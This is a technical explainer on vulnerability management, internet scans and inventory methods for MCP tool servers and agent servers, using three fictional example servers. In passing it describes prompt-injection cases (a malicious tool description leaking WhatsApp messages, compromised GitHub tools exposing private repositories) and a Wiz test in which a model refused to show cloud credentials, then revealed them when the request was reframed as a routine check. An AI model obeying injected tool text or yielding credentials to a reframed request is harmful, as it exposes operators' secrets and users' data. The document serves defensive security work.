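# Vulnerability management and network restriction for AI agent and tool servers

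## What tool servers are and how vulnerability management works

A tool server is a program that offers an AI agent functions to call, such as a database query or a shell command. An agent is a language model working in a loop where the model picks an action, software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Tool servers turn the model's output into queries and file changes on real machines, so they need the same protection as any other program with access to company systems.

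Two established security practices apply. Vulnerability management means routinely finding flaws in the software an organisation runs and fixing them before an attacker uses them. Network restriction limits which machines can reach a program and which machines the program can reach.

Most agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began it in the summer of 2024, and the AI company Anthropic released it as open source that November. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of its development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later. Downloads are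 a poor count of servers, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the upward trend is clear enough. The protocol's versions are named by date. The current one is 2026-07-28, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the planned date for the next.

### One request from end to end

Suppose a support desk employee asks an AI assistant which tickets from the past week mention failed logins. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the specification, calls the assistant application the host. The host runs one client for each server it connects to. In practice, people call the whole application the client, and the difference rarely matters for security.

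Before the model can use the ticket database, it has to know that a tool for it exists. The client therefore sends the ticket server a request named `tools/list`. The server answers with an entry for each tool: a name, a description in plain language, and a schema that sets out which arguments the tool takes. The client places these entries in front of the model together with the employee's question. The model settles on a tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the choice to the server as a `tools/call` request. Without its metadata, the message looks like this:

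```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_tickets",
            "arguments": {"text": "failed login", "days": 7}}}
```

The server checks the arguments, queries the database and returns the matching rows. The client passes them to the model, which either writes an answer for the employee or calls another tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call, and when an agent works unattended, nobody is there to refuse.

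In this exchange, the server connects to the database and the model does not, so the server needs credentials. Here the credential is a database password, but another server might hold a key to a cloud service or a token for somebody's email. The server can also open any file that its operating-system account can open. If it runs behind the company firewall, it can connect to internal machines that an outsider cannot reach.

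Anyone who can make the server act can use all of this. An attacker might call the server directly, exploit a flaw in its code, or use prompt injection, planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as instructions. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a server for the code-hosting site GitHub to which users granted blanket access to act on their behalf. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy material from private repositories into public ones.

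MCP's design limits the data a server receives. The full conversation stays with the host, and a server gets only what the client sends it. But the model reads the tool descriptions of all connected servers together, which weakens this isolation. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server's tool description caused a client to hand over messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

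Anyone who can reach a server that requires no credentials can send it a `tools/list` request. The reply describes what the server can do and exactly how to ask for it. Servers may shorten the list according to the caller's permissions, but the protocol does not require them to. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced the end of the opening handshake that earlier versions needed, so a single self-contained message is now enough to make the request. Defenders can use the same reply as a quick first description of an unfamiliar server, but it omits the credentials the server holds and does not prove that a tool does what its description says.

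### Transports and gateways

A transport is the channel that carries these messages, and the protocol has two standard ones. One is stdio, defined in the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026). The client starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges lines of text with it through standard input and output, the streams every command-line program has. The server opens no network port. It normally runs with the permissions of the person who started the client, and it takes any credentials from its environment, often set in the client's configuration file.

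With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently and many clients can send it requests at a single web address, called the endpoint. How many clients can reach it depends first on the network address the server binds to. If it binds to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, only programs on the same machine can connect directly. If it binds to 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections through every network interface the machine has, and only firewalls limit which other machines can reach it. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommends that local servers bind to loopback and that all servers authenticate their callers. The only requirement it lists alongside these recommendations is that servers check which website a browser request came from, which stops a malicious web page from reaching a local server through a visitor's browser.

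The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) allows custom transports and encourages their developers to reuse the stdio message format over ordinary network connections. A server that uses the stdio message format can therefore still listen on an open port.

Tool servers are often used with larger programs. An agent server runs agents or routes their requests to models and tools. Examples are an agent builder, which lets staff assemble agents from ready-made parts, and a model gateway, which forwards requests to several model providers and holds the keys for all of them. An MCP gateway is a proxy between clients and tool servers that checks, routes and logs requests. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, Streamable HTTP requests must repeat the method and tool name in their headers, so a gateway can permit `search_tickets` and refuse `delete_ticket` without reading the message body. The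 server must reject a request whose headers and body disagree, because otherwise a caller could name a permitted tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body. Older servers don't enforce this rule, so a gateway in front of one still has to read the whole message. The NSA considers such proxies immature and advises caution, particularly with sensitive data.

### Three example servers

The three example servers below belong to the same fictional company. Together they cover the main positions a tool server can occupy.

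| | Server A | Server B | Server C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Reads and writes files for a coding agent | Searches and edits the ticket database | Model gateway with an MCP endpoint |
| Origin | Open-source package from a public registry | The support team's own code | Open-source product |
| Location | A developer's laptop | A machine on the company network | A cloud machine with a public address |
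| Transport | stdio | Streamable HTTP | Streamable HTTP |
| Who can reach it | Its client on the laptop | Every machine on the company network | Anyone on the internet |
| Authentication | None | None | One shared key for all callers |
| What it holds | The developer's source code and login keys | A database account with write access | Keys for model providers and for the tools behind it |

Server C is exposed even though it requires a key. Strangers can still send it traffic, and they could exploit any flaw in the code that runs before the key check.

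### The vulnerability management cycle

Vulnerability management is a cycle of inventory, detection, prioritisation, repair and verification. Much of it depends on the CVE system, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier so that a vendor's notice, a scanner's report and a repair ticket can all refer to the same flaw.

CVE-2025-49596 illustrates the steps of vulnerability management. It is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test their servers, and it let an attacker run code on the developer's machine through crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed it. An organisation with a working inventory could look up which machines had the Inspector and in which version. Detection means comparing those versions with 0.14.1, since every older copy is vulnerable. Prioritisation means deciding which repairs to do first, and this one should rank high because the flaw gives attackers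 control of developers' machines. Repair means upgrading the program or removing it. Verification means checking that the new version is running, because a process that started before the upgrade can keep running the old code.

Organisations have more known flaws than they have time to fix, so most of the debate in this field is about which to fix first. To help them decide, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, or KEV catalog. SecurityWeek reported that a flaw is listed only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy such as a patch. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that established the catalog, cites a study of data going back to 2019 in which attackers had used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. Of those, 42% were in use on the day of disclosure and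 75% within 28 days. An organisation that prioritises by severity score alone may therefore spend weeks on flaws nobody exploits while leaving open a lower-scoring one that attackers are using. A newer directive, BOD 26-04 of June 2026, sets the repair deadlines for US civilian agencies.

The catalog covers some tool servers much better than others. Server C runs a public product, so its flaws can receive CVE numbers and be added to the catalog after an attack. The same is true of server A, although few people may be looking for flaws in a small package. Server B is the support team's own code, so its flaws are unlikely ever to get CVE numbers, and a search that finds none is not evidence that the server is safe. A scanner that compares version numbers also won't detect server B's lack of authentication, because that is a configuration choice.

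### Why tool servers escape the cycle

Organizations usually build inventories from purchasing records, central software installation and network scans. None of these detects Server A, because the developer added it with a few lines in a configuration file, paid nothing, and opened no port. The protocol's first design principle is that servers should be extremely easy to build. The NSA warns that this ease lets developers deploy servers quickly without fully understanding the security implications.

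Some tool servers arrive inside software that the organisation has already approved. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio and the 3D program Cinema 4D both gained built-in MCP servers in September 2026. A routine update can therefore put a tool server on a designer's workstation. Other tool servers run remotely at another company, and an employee who connects to one leaves no new program for an inventory tool to find. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in the directory for its Claude assistant.

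Authentication is the other large gap. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional for every implementation. This is reasonable in some cases, since a stdio server has no network callers to identify and a server that provides public weather data may not need to identify its callers. But a server's use can change while its settings stay the same. The NSA describes a developer who deploys a trivial weather server without restrictions, which somebody later repurposes to handle data about the people or assets at a location. Such a server can follow the protocol correctly, run the newest version of every library, and still answer anyone who connects.

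Repair is difficult because many popular servers no longer have active maintainers. A newly found flaw in one of them may never get a patch, so the organisation has to remove the server or fix the code itself. Verification is also difficult because a server's tools can change after the server is approved, often without needing fresh approval. The ordinary cycle tracks version numbers, but the customer may not see a new one when a remote server's tools change.

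### The two guidance documents

Governments have responded with advice. The NSA published its information sheet on MCP in May 2026, primarily for US national security systems and defence contractors, though it intends the sheet for wider use. Shortly before that, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Neither document is binding, and the six agencies describe their guide as general in nature.

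The NSA asks organisations to prefer maintained projects, confine each tool to the access it needs, filter outgoing connections and log every call. It also asks them to keep an inventory of agents and tools with their versions and patch history, track MCP-related flaws through a formal process, and regularly scan networks for servers that lack authentication or approval. The six agencies, which write about agents in general, ask for least privilege (only the permissions a task requires), a trusted registry of third-party components, and a regularly checked list of approved tools and versions. They want organisations to handle this within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of building a separate discipline for AI, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

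The NSA contributed to both documents, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent sources would give. Neither document measures whether organisations that follow its advice suffer fewer break-ins. The NSA argues mostly from demonstrations and flaws that security researchers have published, and the six agencies argue mostly from invented scenarios. Parts of the NSA's sheet are also out of date because it addresses the November 2025 version of the protocol. The July 2026 version removed protocol-level sessions, which the NSA warns can be stolen, and no longer lets servers send their own requests to clients. The NSA's main criticism still applies because authorisation remains optional.

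The limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is the hardest part of the six agencies' advice to reconcile with how companies use agents. Server B can edit customer tickets, which often contain personal data, so a strict reading of the advice would rule out connecting an agent to it.

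## How many tool servers are open to the internet

Thousands of tool servers accept connections from anyone on the internet without credentials, but nobody has a reliable total. The highest count from a direct scan, made in May 2026, is over 21,000 MCP servers. Published figures for the share that require no credentials range from about 23% to 100%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

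### How a scan works

Researchers usually begin with Shodan, FOFA or Censys, search engines that continually contact addresses across the internet and store the replies. A search for text typical of MCP returns a long list of candidates, but many are ordinary web services. The researchers' own program then sends each candidate an `initialize` request, the first message of the handshake that MCP used until July 2026, and keeps those that send back a valid reply. Next it sends `tools/list`. Most teams don't go on to send `tools/call`, because that request could delete a record or add to somebody's bill.

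Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, started with 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan and confirmed 7,973 as live MCP servers. They checked 100 of those by hand and found that one was not an MCP server, so their list probably contains few false entries. The number of servers a scan misses is harder to estimate. Cruz, in *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, describes a scan by the security-ratings company Bitsight that tried only the paths `/mcp`, `/sse` and `/` on each machine. It would have missed any server at another path, or one whose hostname and headers gave no hint of MCP.

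### The published counts

The 2025 scans found few servers. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the security company Knostic identified 1,862 and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without authentication. The search method made this result more likely, because Knostic looked for servers that answered a handshake without credentials and so had already excluded most that require them. Goldberg calls every discovered server insecure, and Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* repeated this as 1,862 servers with no authentication, though the hand check covered only 119.

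TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, counted only servers with neither client authentication nor encryption. TrendAI's *MCP Security* reported 492 such servers in July 2025. They offered 1,402 tools in total, and about 74% of the servers were on the major cloud providers. A few months later, TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reported 1,467. Bitsight's scan, published in December 2025, found roughly 1,000 servers without authorisation.

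Censys began scanning for MCP itself on 24 April 2026. Four days later, according to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses, and 11,379 of those services offered at least one tool. Censys categorized the services by their tools' names and put 687 under system control, which covers shell access, running commands and managing processes. By 6 May its dataset held over 21,000 servers. This two-thirds rise in eight days is probably due more to the new scanner finding existing servers than to new servers coming online.

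Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, drew candidate servers from eleven sources, including package registries and public records of web certificates. He confirmed 640 servers in four runs during July 2026 and tested 414 of them by sending live requests to their tools. Of those 414, 380 lacked OAuth, a standard in which a user logs in and approves access, and the client receives a token limited to that access.

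The latest figure comes from a personal blog, where Aleinikov (2026) reports in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* that 53% of the 8,774 remote servers in the AllMCPs directory require no authentication.

| Source | Date of count | Servers counted | Open without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg (Knostic) | 2025 | 1,862 | 119 of the 119 checked |
| TrendAI | July 2025 | 492 | All, by selection |
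| TrendAI | Some months later | 1,467 | All, by selection |
| Cruz (Bitsight) | December 2025 | About 1,000 | All, by selection |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 services | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 3,233 (40.55%) |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | 106 of 464 in the third run |
| Aleinikov | December 2026 | 8,774 directory entries | 53% |

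Only the two TrendAI scans in the table come from the same team and use roughly the same definition. They suggest that the number of open servers tripled within months. The other differences between rows reflect both growth and changes in method, so the table as a whole can't be read as a growth curve.

### No OAuth and no authentication

Two of the studies can be compared directly, because each measured both the lack of OAuth and the lack of any authentication.

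| | No OAuth | No authentication at all |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 69.55% of 7,973 | 40.55% of 7,973 |
| Padilla | 91.8% of 414 | 22.8% of 464 |

Padilla reports the higher figure for OAuth and the lower figure for authentication as a whole. The difference between the columns is the servers that use something simpler than OAuth, usually a fixed token or key that the operator hands out. Zhou and colleagues found such a secret on 29% of their servers. Server C, the model gateway with one shared key, belongs in this group. It lacks OAuth, but nobody can use its tools without the key.

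Padilla blurs the difference when he calls 91.8% the rate of unauthenticated servers. The figure is also probably too high for the whole internet, because he confirmed a server only if it answered the handshake without credentials and set aside those that returned an authentication error. A server that requires an OAuth login at the first message therefore never entered his sample. Zhou and colleagues kept servers that require credentials, so their 40.55% is the better estimate of the share of reachable servers that are open. Their categories are still slightly off, since 32 of the 1,118 OAuth servers they examined by hand turned out to require no authentication.

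Padilla reports that some of the fixed tokens he documented were predictable or empty, so a few servers in the middle group are open in practice.

### What counts as one server

Counts of open servers depend on whether the unit is an address, a service or a deployment. Censys found two or more MCP services on 21.4% of its addresses, and one address hosted 177. More than a third of its services, 4,823, respond only to requests that specify their hostname. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates by address and port, which can merge many of these hostname-only services into one entry. This probably explains part of the difference between their 3,233 open servers and the 11,379 services that listed tools for Censys.

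Duplicates can also inflate the counts. In the same hand examination of 1,118 OAuth servers, Zhou and colleagues discarded 387 as redundant, mostly copies of one deployment under several names or addresses. Censys compared the tools each service offered and found that 42.6% of services had exactly the same set as at least one other. One family of 319 services, each named after a local area code, appears to serve local government. Its operator could remove all of them from the list by requiring a login.

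Some widely quoted totals count registry entries rather than running servers. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an Ox Security report whose title refers to 15,465 MCP servers. These are entries in three public registries, from which Ox analysed 5,095 unique hostnames. More than 2% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere. A registry entry may describe a package that people run only on their laptops, or a service that closed months ago.

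### Public servers, demonstrations and decoys

Some servers are open because their owners want them to be. Bitsight found a few that only let AI applications read a product's public documentation, and requiring a login there would protect nothing. Aleinikov's 53% probably includes many servers that are open on purpose, because operators list servers in a directory for others to use.

Others hold nothing of value. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the unauthenticated servers in their study and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one gave access to a company's customer database. The company had built the server for internal use and forgotten to add authentication, so anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Server B would be much like this if somebody gave it a public address.

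Researchers also set up honeypots, which imitate vulnerable servers to record who attacks them. Bitsight found more than 1,100 apparent honeypots posing as servers that use SSE, the older network transport that Streamable HTTP replaced. All those it sampled returned the same session number, had hundreds of open ports, and failed to complete a handshake. Honeypots could therefore make up much of the total in TrendAI's second scan, in which 1,227 of the 1,467 servers used SSE, if that scan accepted the first reply as proof. Requiring a full handshake would have excluded them. Censys found a server named `prod-corp-mcp-server` that advertised database settings and what looked like API keys for 18 hosts, and concluded that it was most likely a honeypot or a fabricated test.

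### Listing tools and calling them

A server may list its tools to anyone and still refuse to run them. Censys never called a tool, and it acknowledges that one named `shell_exec` may do nothing or may require a personal token. It classed 687 services as system control because their tool names suggest it, but nobody has shown that strangers can use all of them. About 90 advertise a tool called `run_command`, `execute_command` or something similar.

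The cloud security company Wiz did call tools, though only those that read data. Its *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% of the exposed servers it studied gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, about 42% returned real data when called, and about 10% led to a sensitive system. If the 11,379 services that listed tools for Censys were like the servers that listed theirs for Wiz, roughly 6,800 would return data and 1,600 would lead to a sensitive system. This is a rough guess, because Wiz studied servers in corporate cloud accounts, while Censys counted everything it could reach, including hobby projects.

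Among the sensitive cases, one server returned a named person's retirement-account balance without a login, and another gave access to an internal issue tracker that held security cases and passwords. Some servers' tools included a language model that could run shell commands. One model that Wiz tested refused a request to show the cloud credentials, then revealed them when Wiz described the same action as a routine check. Wiz didn't test the tools that create, change or delete records, so it doesn't know how many would have worked.

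### Two figures that need checking

Censys's report counts 687 services that offer system control, and Padilla reports the same number of individual tools that run shell commands without authentication across his 640 servers. He cites Censys for the total of 21,000 but presents 687 as his own measurement. His other results make it hard to accept that the two counts match by chance. In the three runs for which he reports the figure, he found 17, 41 and 35 servers with unauthenticated shell execution. Even if no server appeared twice, 687 tools would mean an average of more than seven shell tools on each. Until somebody repeats the count, it is safer to treat both 21,000 and 687 as Censys's figures, with no independent confirmation.

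The second problem concerns protocol versions. Censys reports that 89.4% of its services used version 2025-03-26, which it calls the latest, though Zhou and colleagues list two later ones, from June and November 2025. Wiz reports that nearly all the servers it found used 2024-11-05, the original version. These findings can't both be true of the same population. Censys and Wiz probably proposed different versions in the handshake and got them back, because a server that supported the client's proposed version had to reply with that same version. Bitsight's published probe, for example, proposes 2024-11-05, and its expected reply contains the same version.

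If so, neither share measures how old the servers' software is, because a server that accepts the original version may also accept the newest. Wiz would also lose its support for the explanation that servers lack authentication because most still run a version from before MCP had any. The July 2026 version drops the handshake, so a scanner that sends only `initialize` could miss servers that support no earlier version.

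### Exposed agent servers

Scans find far more agent servers and related AI software than MCP servers. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found 44 AI products at 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026. The total depends on what Censys includes. Cybersecurity Dive, working from a preview of the same research, gave 183,000 for October 2025, about 12% more.

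The most common product was n8n, a workflow program that connects companies' agents to other services and stores the credentials for them. Censys found it on 113,926 hosts. Of the hosts that reported a version, 76.1% ran one with at least one flaw rated 9.0 or higher out of 10 for severity. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, notes that this doesn't show that attackers could exploit those hosts. A flaw may work only with a login or a particular setting.

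OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their accounts, spread faster. Its first release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026, and six days later Censys found two panels on the internet. The count rose to 21,639 on 31 January and 85,478 on 7 April. Sabin cites more than 54,000 from the October report, whose other counts date from July. If this count does too, exposure fell by more than a third between April and July.

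Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, which covers the January count, reports that most of the panels required a token before a visitor could do anything. In February, however, SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported that the ratings firm SecurityScorecard had found that attackers could take over tens of thousands of installations through misconfigured access controls and known flaws.

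The way a scan tests for a login also affects its results. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind an HTTP authentication gate. Many programs show their own login page instead, and a test for the HTTP gate alone would count them as open, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to how many of the endpoints strangers can use.

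Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes the newest scan, a daily search for 15 programs that use language models to find and break into vulnerable systems. Abdullahi (2026), in *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*, reports about 4,200 exposed copies. A company that finds one on its own addresses has to determine whether its security testers or an intruder installed it.

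### Servers and harm that scans miss

Of the three example servers, only server C could appear in an internet scan. Server A uses stdio, so it has no port to contact, and Padilla thinks such local servers may be the majority of all MCP deployments. Server B is behind a firewall. Wiz, which can see inside cloud accounts, found MCP in 80% of cloud environments, and about one in six of those had an exposed server. An internet scan would find no MCP server in the other five-sixths.

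Studies of source code give a partial view of what runs on private networks. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the code of 14,353 listed servers. Nearly a tenth appeared to accept connections on every network interface, disable authentication, or allow browser requests from any website, but the share fell to 6.83% after correction for false alarms. Muncaster also mentions a June 2025 analysis of 7,000 servers by Backslash Security, which found hundreds that anyone on the same local network could reach. These results describe how the software behaves when run as written, but don't show how many companies run it that way.

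The scans also don't measure harm. Strangers are certainly looking for these servers, but there is less evidence of attacks. A 2026 diary from the SANS Internet Storm Center examines 14 days of logs from one small web host that ran no AI software and finds systematic probing for MCP servers and AI configuration files. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up decoy MCP servers, some open and some protected by a key. *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) reports no exploitation attempts specific to MCP on these decoys. That result is more than a year old and predates the largest counts.

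A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that open servers are safe, because an owner could lose data without noticing. Wiz explains that a malicious call to an open server looks almost the same as a legitimate one. The server uses its own stored credential, the database behind it receives a valid request, and no log shows a failed login.

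## Building and keeping an inventory

No single kind of data covers all three example servers, so an inventory has to combine several kinds. Few organisations seem to have managed this yet. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about. That figure may be high because Token Security, a security vendor, commissioned the survey. The survey also counted agents, not tool servers.

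| Where to look | Server A (laptop, stdio) | Server B (company network) | Server C (public cloud machine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network scan | Misses it | Finds it from inside the network | Finds it, but can't list its tools without the key |
| Client configuration files | Finds it | Finds it if a client lists its address | Finds it if a client lists its address |
| Running processes | Finds it while the client is open | Finds it if its host has monitoring software | Finds it if its host has monitoring software |
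| Code repositories and build files | Finds it only if the developer saved the configuration with the code | Finds its source code | Finds it only if a repository holds its deployment files |
| Cloud and container listings | Misses it | Finds it only if it runs in a listed account | Finds it |
| Identity-provider grants | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Outbound traffic logs | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it when an employee's client calls it |

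### Network scans

A network scan contacts a range of addresses and ports and tests what replies. For an inventory, it should run from inside the company network as well as from the internet. It should also try known hostnames, since many services respond only to requests that specify one.

MCP has no fixed port or path, so a scanner looks for web services on open ports and then tries likely paths on each. Knostic's program tried the site's root first, then paths such as `/mcp`, `/api/mcp` and `/v1/messages`. A success code alone is weak evidence of an MCP server, because many websites return a page for any path. Knostic's program therefore checked that the reply used JSON-RPC, the message format MCP is built on, repeated the request's ID, and contained a result describing the server.

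Knostic's test used `initialize`, but a scanner now needs to send a second kind of request too, or it will miss some servers. The Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) divides servers into modern ones, which use version 2026-07-28 or later, legacy ones, which expect the `initialize` handshake, and dual-era ones, which accept both. A modern-only server rejects `initialize`, while a legacy server may respond to a modern request with any error, or not respond at all.

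The modern test is a request named `server/discover`. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), every modern server must support it. The reply lists the protocol versions the server accepts and its capabilities, such as tools, and usually gives the name and version of the server software. The request has to carry its protocol version and method in the headers, or the server will reject it. A scanner can start with this request and choose its next step from the reply:

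| Reply to `server/discover` | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A valid result | Modern or dual-era server | Record it and send `tools/list` |
| Status 400 with an error format that the modern protocol defines | Modern server that rejected the version or the headers | Correct the request and try again |
| A demand for credentials | Protected service, possibly MCP | Keep it as a candidate and find its owner |
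| Any other error, or no reply | Legacy server, or not MCP | Send `initialize` |

If `initialize` also fails, the scanner should try the older SSE transport by sending a GET request and waiting for an event named `endpoint`, which gives the address for further messages.

A scanner built on the official TypeScript library may skip the modern test, `server/discover`. The Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that the library's client uses the old handshake by default and tries `server/discover` first only in automatic mode. The open-source scanner mcpsweep sends both requests. By default it only connects and lists what a server offers, so it is safer to run against working systems.

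Server B answers either test if the scanner can reach it, but a firewall between two parts of the company network can block the scanner. Server C requires its key, but the inventory should still include it. Qualys' *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT for AI* adds that some servers listen on random high ports or sit behind proxies, so a scan of only the usual web ports will miss them.

### Configuration files and running processes

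An MCP client needs to know which servers to start or contact, and it usually keeps that list in a configuration file. On the developer's laptop, the entries for servers A and B might look like this:

```json
{"mcpServers": {
  "files":   {"command": "npx", "args": ["-y", "file-server"]},
  "tickets": {"url": "http://tickets.internal:8080/mcp"}}}
```

The command `npx` runs a package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, downloading it first if necessary. The first entry identifies server A's package but not its version, because the developer didn't specify one. The second shows that this laptop uses server B. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a similar example for the coding agent Codex CLI, with one local and one remote server in the same file. Laptop files can therefore reveal servers on other machines, including ones a network scan can't reach.

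Finding all the configuration files is difficult. agent-bom's *Scanning & Discovery* lists paths for 20 clients, which use several file formats. Tenable's *MCP JSON Config Detected (Windows)* (2025) describes a check that finds known MCP files in JSON format during an ordinary vulnerability scan. This is convenient for companies that already run Tenable's scanner, but Codex CLI keeps its settings in a TOML file and the agent Goose in a YAML file, so a JSON check would miss both. Published paths also differ for the same client. For Claude Desktop, agent-bom gives a macOS library folder, while Obsidian Security gives a folder under `~/.config`. Some configurations are in project folders instead of the user's home folder, and APIsec's command-line tool searches those as well.

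Endpoint security software can collect this information automatically. Microsoft has a preview feature in Defender for Endpoint that finds supported agents on Windows machines, along with the local and remote MCP servers in their configurations. The details include the device, the user, the agent's version, and when it was first detected, according to Microsoft's instructions. The feature only discovers agents and doesn't assess their security. It would miss server A on a Mac. It also counts an agent once per user and device, even if that person runs it in 15 project folders. Each folder could have its own servers, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of tool servers.

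A configuration entry doesn't prove that a server runs. Runlayer, whose product detects AI clients, treats a leftover folder as weaker evidence than an installed program or an exact configuration file. A list of running processes is better evidence of use, but a stdio server normally runs only while its client is open. A process list taken at night would probably miss server A, while software that records every process start would catch it. Process data also reveals servers that listen only on the loopback address.

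Listing server A's tools is riskier than listing those of server B, which is already running. Server A must be started before it can list its tools, and starting it means executing a package nobody has approved. An inventory program should start server A in an isolated environment or take the tool list from the client's records.

The collector also has to handle secrets, because configuration files often contain them. GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* reports 24,008 unique secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025. Any collector should remove sensitive values from its results, as Tenable's check does, so that the inventory doesn't become a store of secrets.

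### Code repositories and cloud listings

Searching code repositories is the best way to find server B before anyone deploys it. Its build files list an MCP library as a dependency, which Qualys treats as an early sign of deployment. The repository usually shows which team wrote the code, which a network scan can't determine. Build files can also show other risks, such as deprecated packages installed by coding agents. But a repository doesn't show whether the code is running, where, or with what settings.

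Cloud and container listings answer some of those questions. A cloud provider can list every machine and container in an account with its network addresses. Server C appears in that list with its public address, and the name of its software image may identify the product. Server B appears only if the company hosts it in such an account. The list won't necessarily show that a program uses MCP, so the network scanner should test the listed addresses.

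These listings cover only accounts the organisation knows about. Padilla found that many public MCP servers run on services such as Vercel and Hugging Face Spaces, where a developer can publish one quickly from a personal account. Agent platforms need a separate check. Microsoft's discovery tools also cover agents built in its own Copilot Studio and Foundry, as well as in Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Obsidian Security recommends getting a list of registered MCP connections from each platform, including n8n and ChatGPT Enterprise. These connections can lead to servers at other companies, which a listing of the organisation's own machines would miss.

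### Login grants and traffic logs

An identity provider, the service employees use to log in to company applications, usually records which outside applications they have allowed to use their accounts. If an employee connects a remote tool server to the company's email, the record shows the server's name and the access it received.

None of the three example servers would appear among these grants, because servers A and B don't ask for a login and server C accepts a shared key. This gap is common. Qualys cites research by the security company Astrix in which 53% of servers relied on static secrets such as API keys. A grant made directly at another service, such as GitHub, may appear only in that service's settings. Grants can also remain after the employee stops using the server, so they don't prove current use.

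Traffic logs show which servers are in use. One source of these logs is a secure web gateway, a proxy that company devices use to reach the internet. According to the network company Cloudflare, a gateway that decrypts traffic can link a request to a user and device and read the MCP headers. Without decryption, it may record only the destination. Cloudflare's tutorial shows how to search these logs for MCP messages and separate calls to approved servers from calls to unapproved ones.

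The search has to cover message bodies as well as headers. The Model Context Protocol has required the `Mcp-Method` header only since July 2026 and didn't define `MCP-Protocol-Version` until June 2025, but method names such as `tools/call` appear in the bodies of both old and new requests.

Outbound logs show server C when an employee's client calls it through the gateway, but not when a laptop bypasses the gateway. They don't show calls to server B, whose traffic stays inside the company, or to server A, which exchanges messages with its client without using the network. The logs might show a laptop downloading server A's package, but that doesn't prove anyone ran it.

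An MCP gateway's logs cover only the servers behind it, so they can't be used to find servers that employees contact directly. They are still useful for server C, which forwards calls to other tools. The tool servers behind it should appear in its settings and logs, and each needs its own inventory entry.

### The inventory record

Each entry should contain enough detail for somebody to find the server, judge the damage it could do and contact the person responsible. For server B, it might look like this:

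| Field | Entry for server B | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Support team, with one named person | Code repository, then confirmation from the team |
| Host | `tickets-01`, a virtual machine | Company list of machines |
| Transport | Streamable HTTP | Network scan |
| Address | `http://tickets.internal:8080/mcp` | Network scan or client configuration |
| Version | Software build 214; MCP 2025-11-25 | Deployment record; network scan |
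| Tools offered | `search_tickets`, `edit_ticket` | `tools/list` |
| Credentials held | Ticket-database account with write access | Owner and server configuration |
| Data reached | Ticket text, customer names, email addresses | Owner and database permissions |
| Last seen | 4 December 2026 | Latest successful check |

A scan can fill in the address and the tools, but the owner, credentials and data usually have to come from a person or from inspecting the host. The credentials field should give the account name and where its password is stored, but never the password itself.

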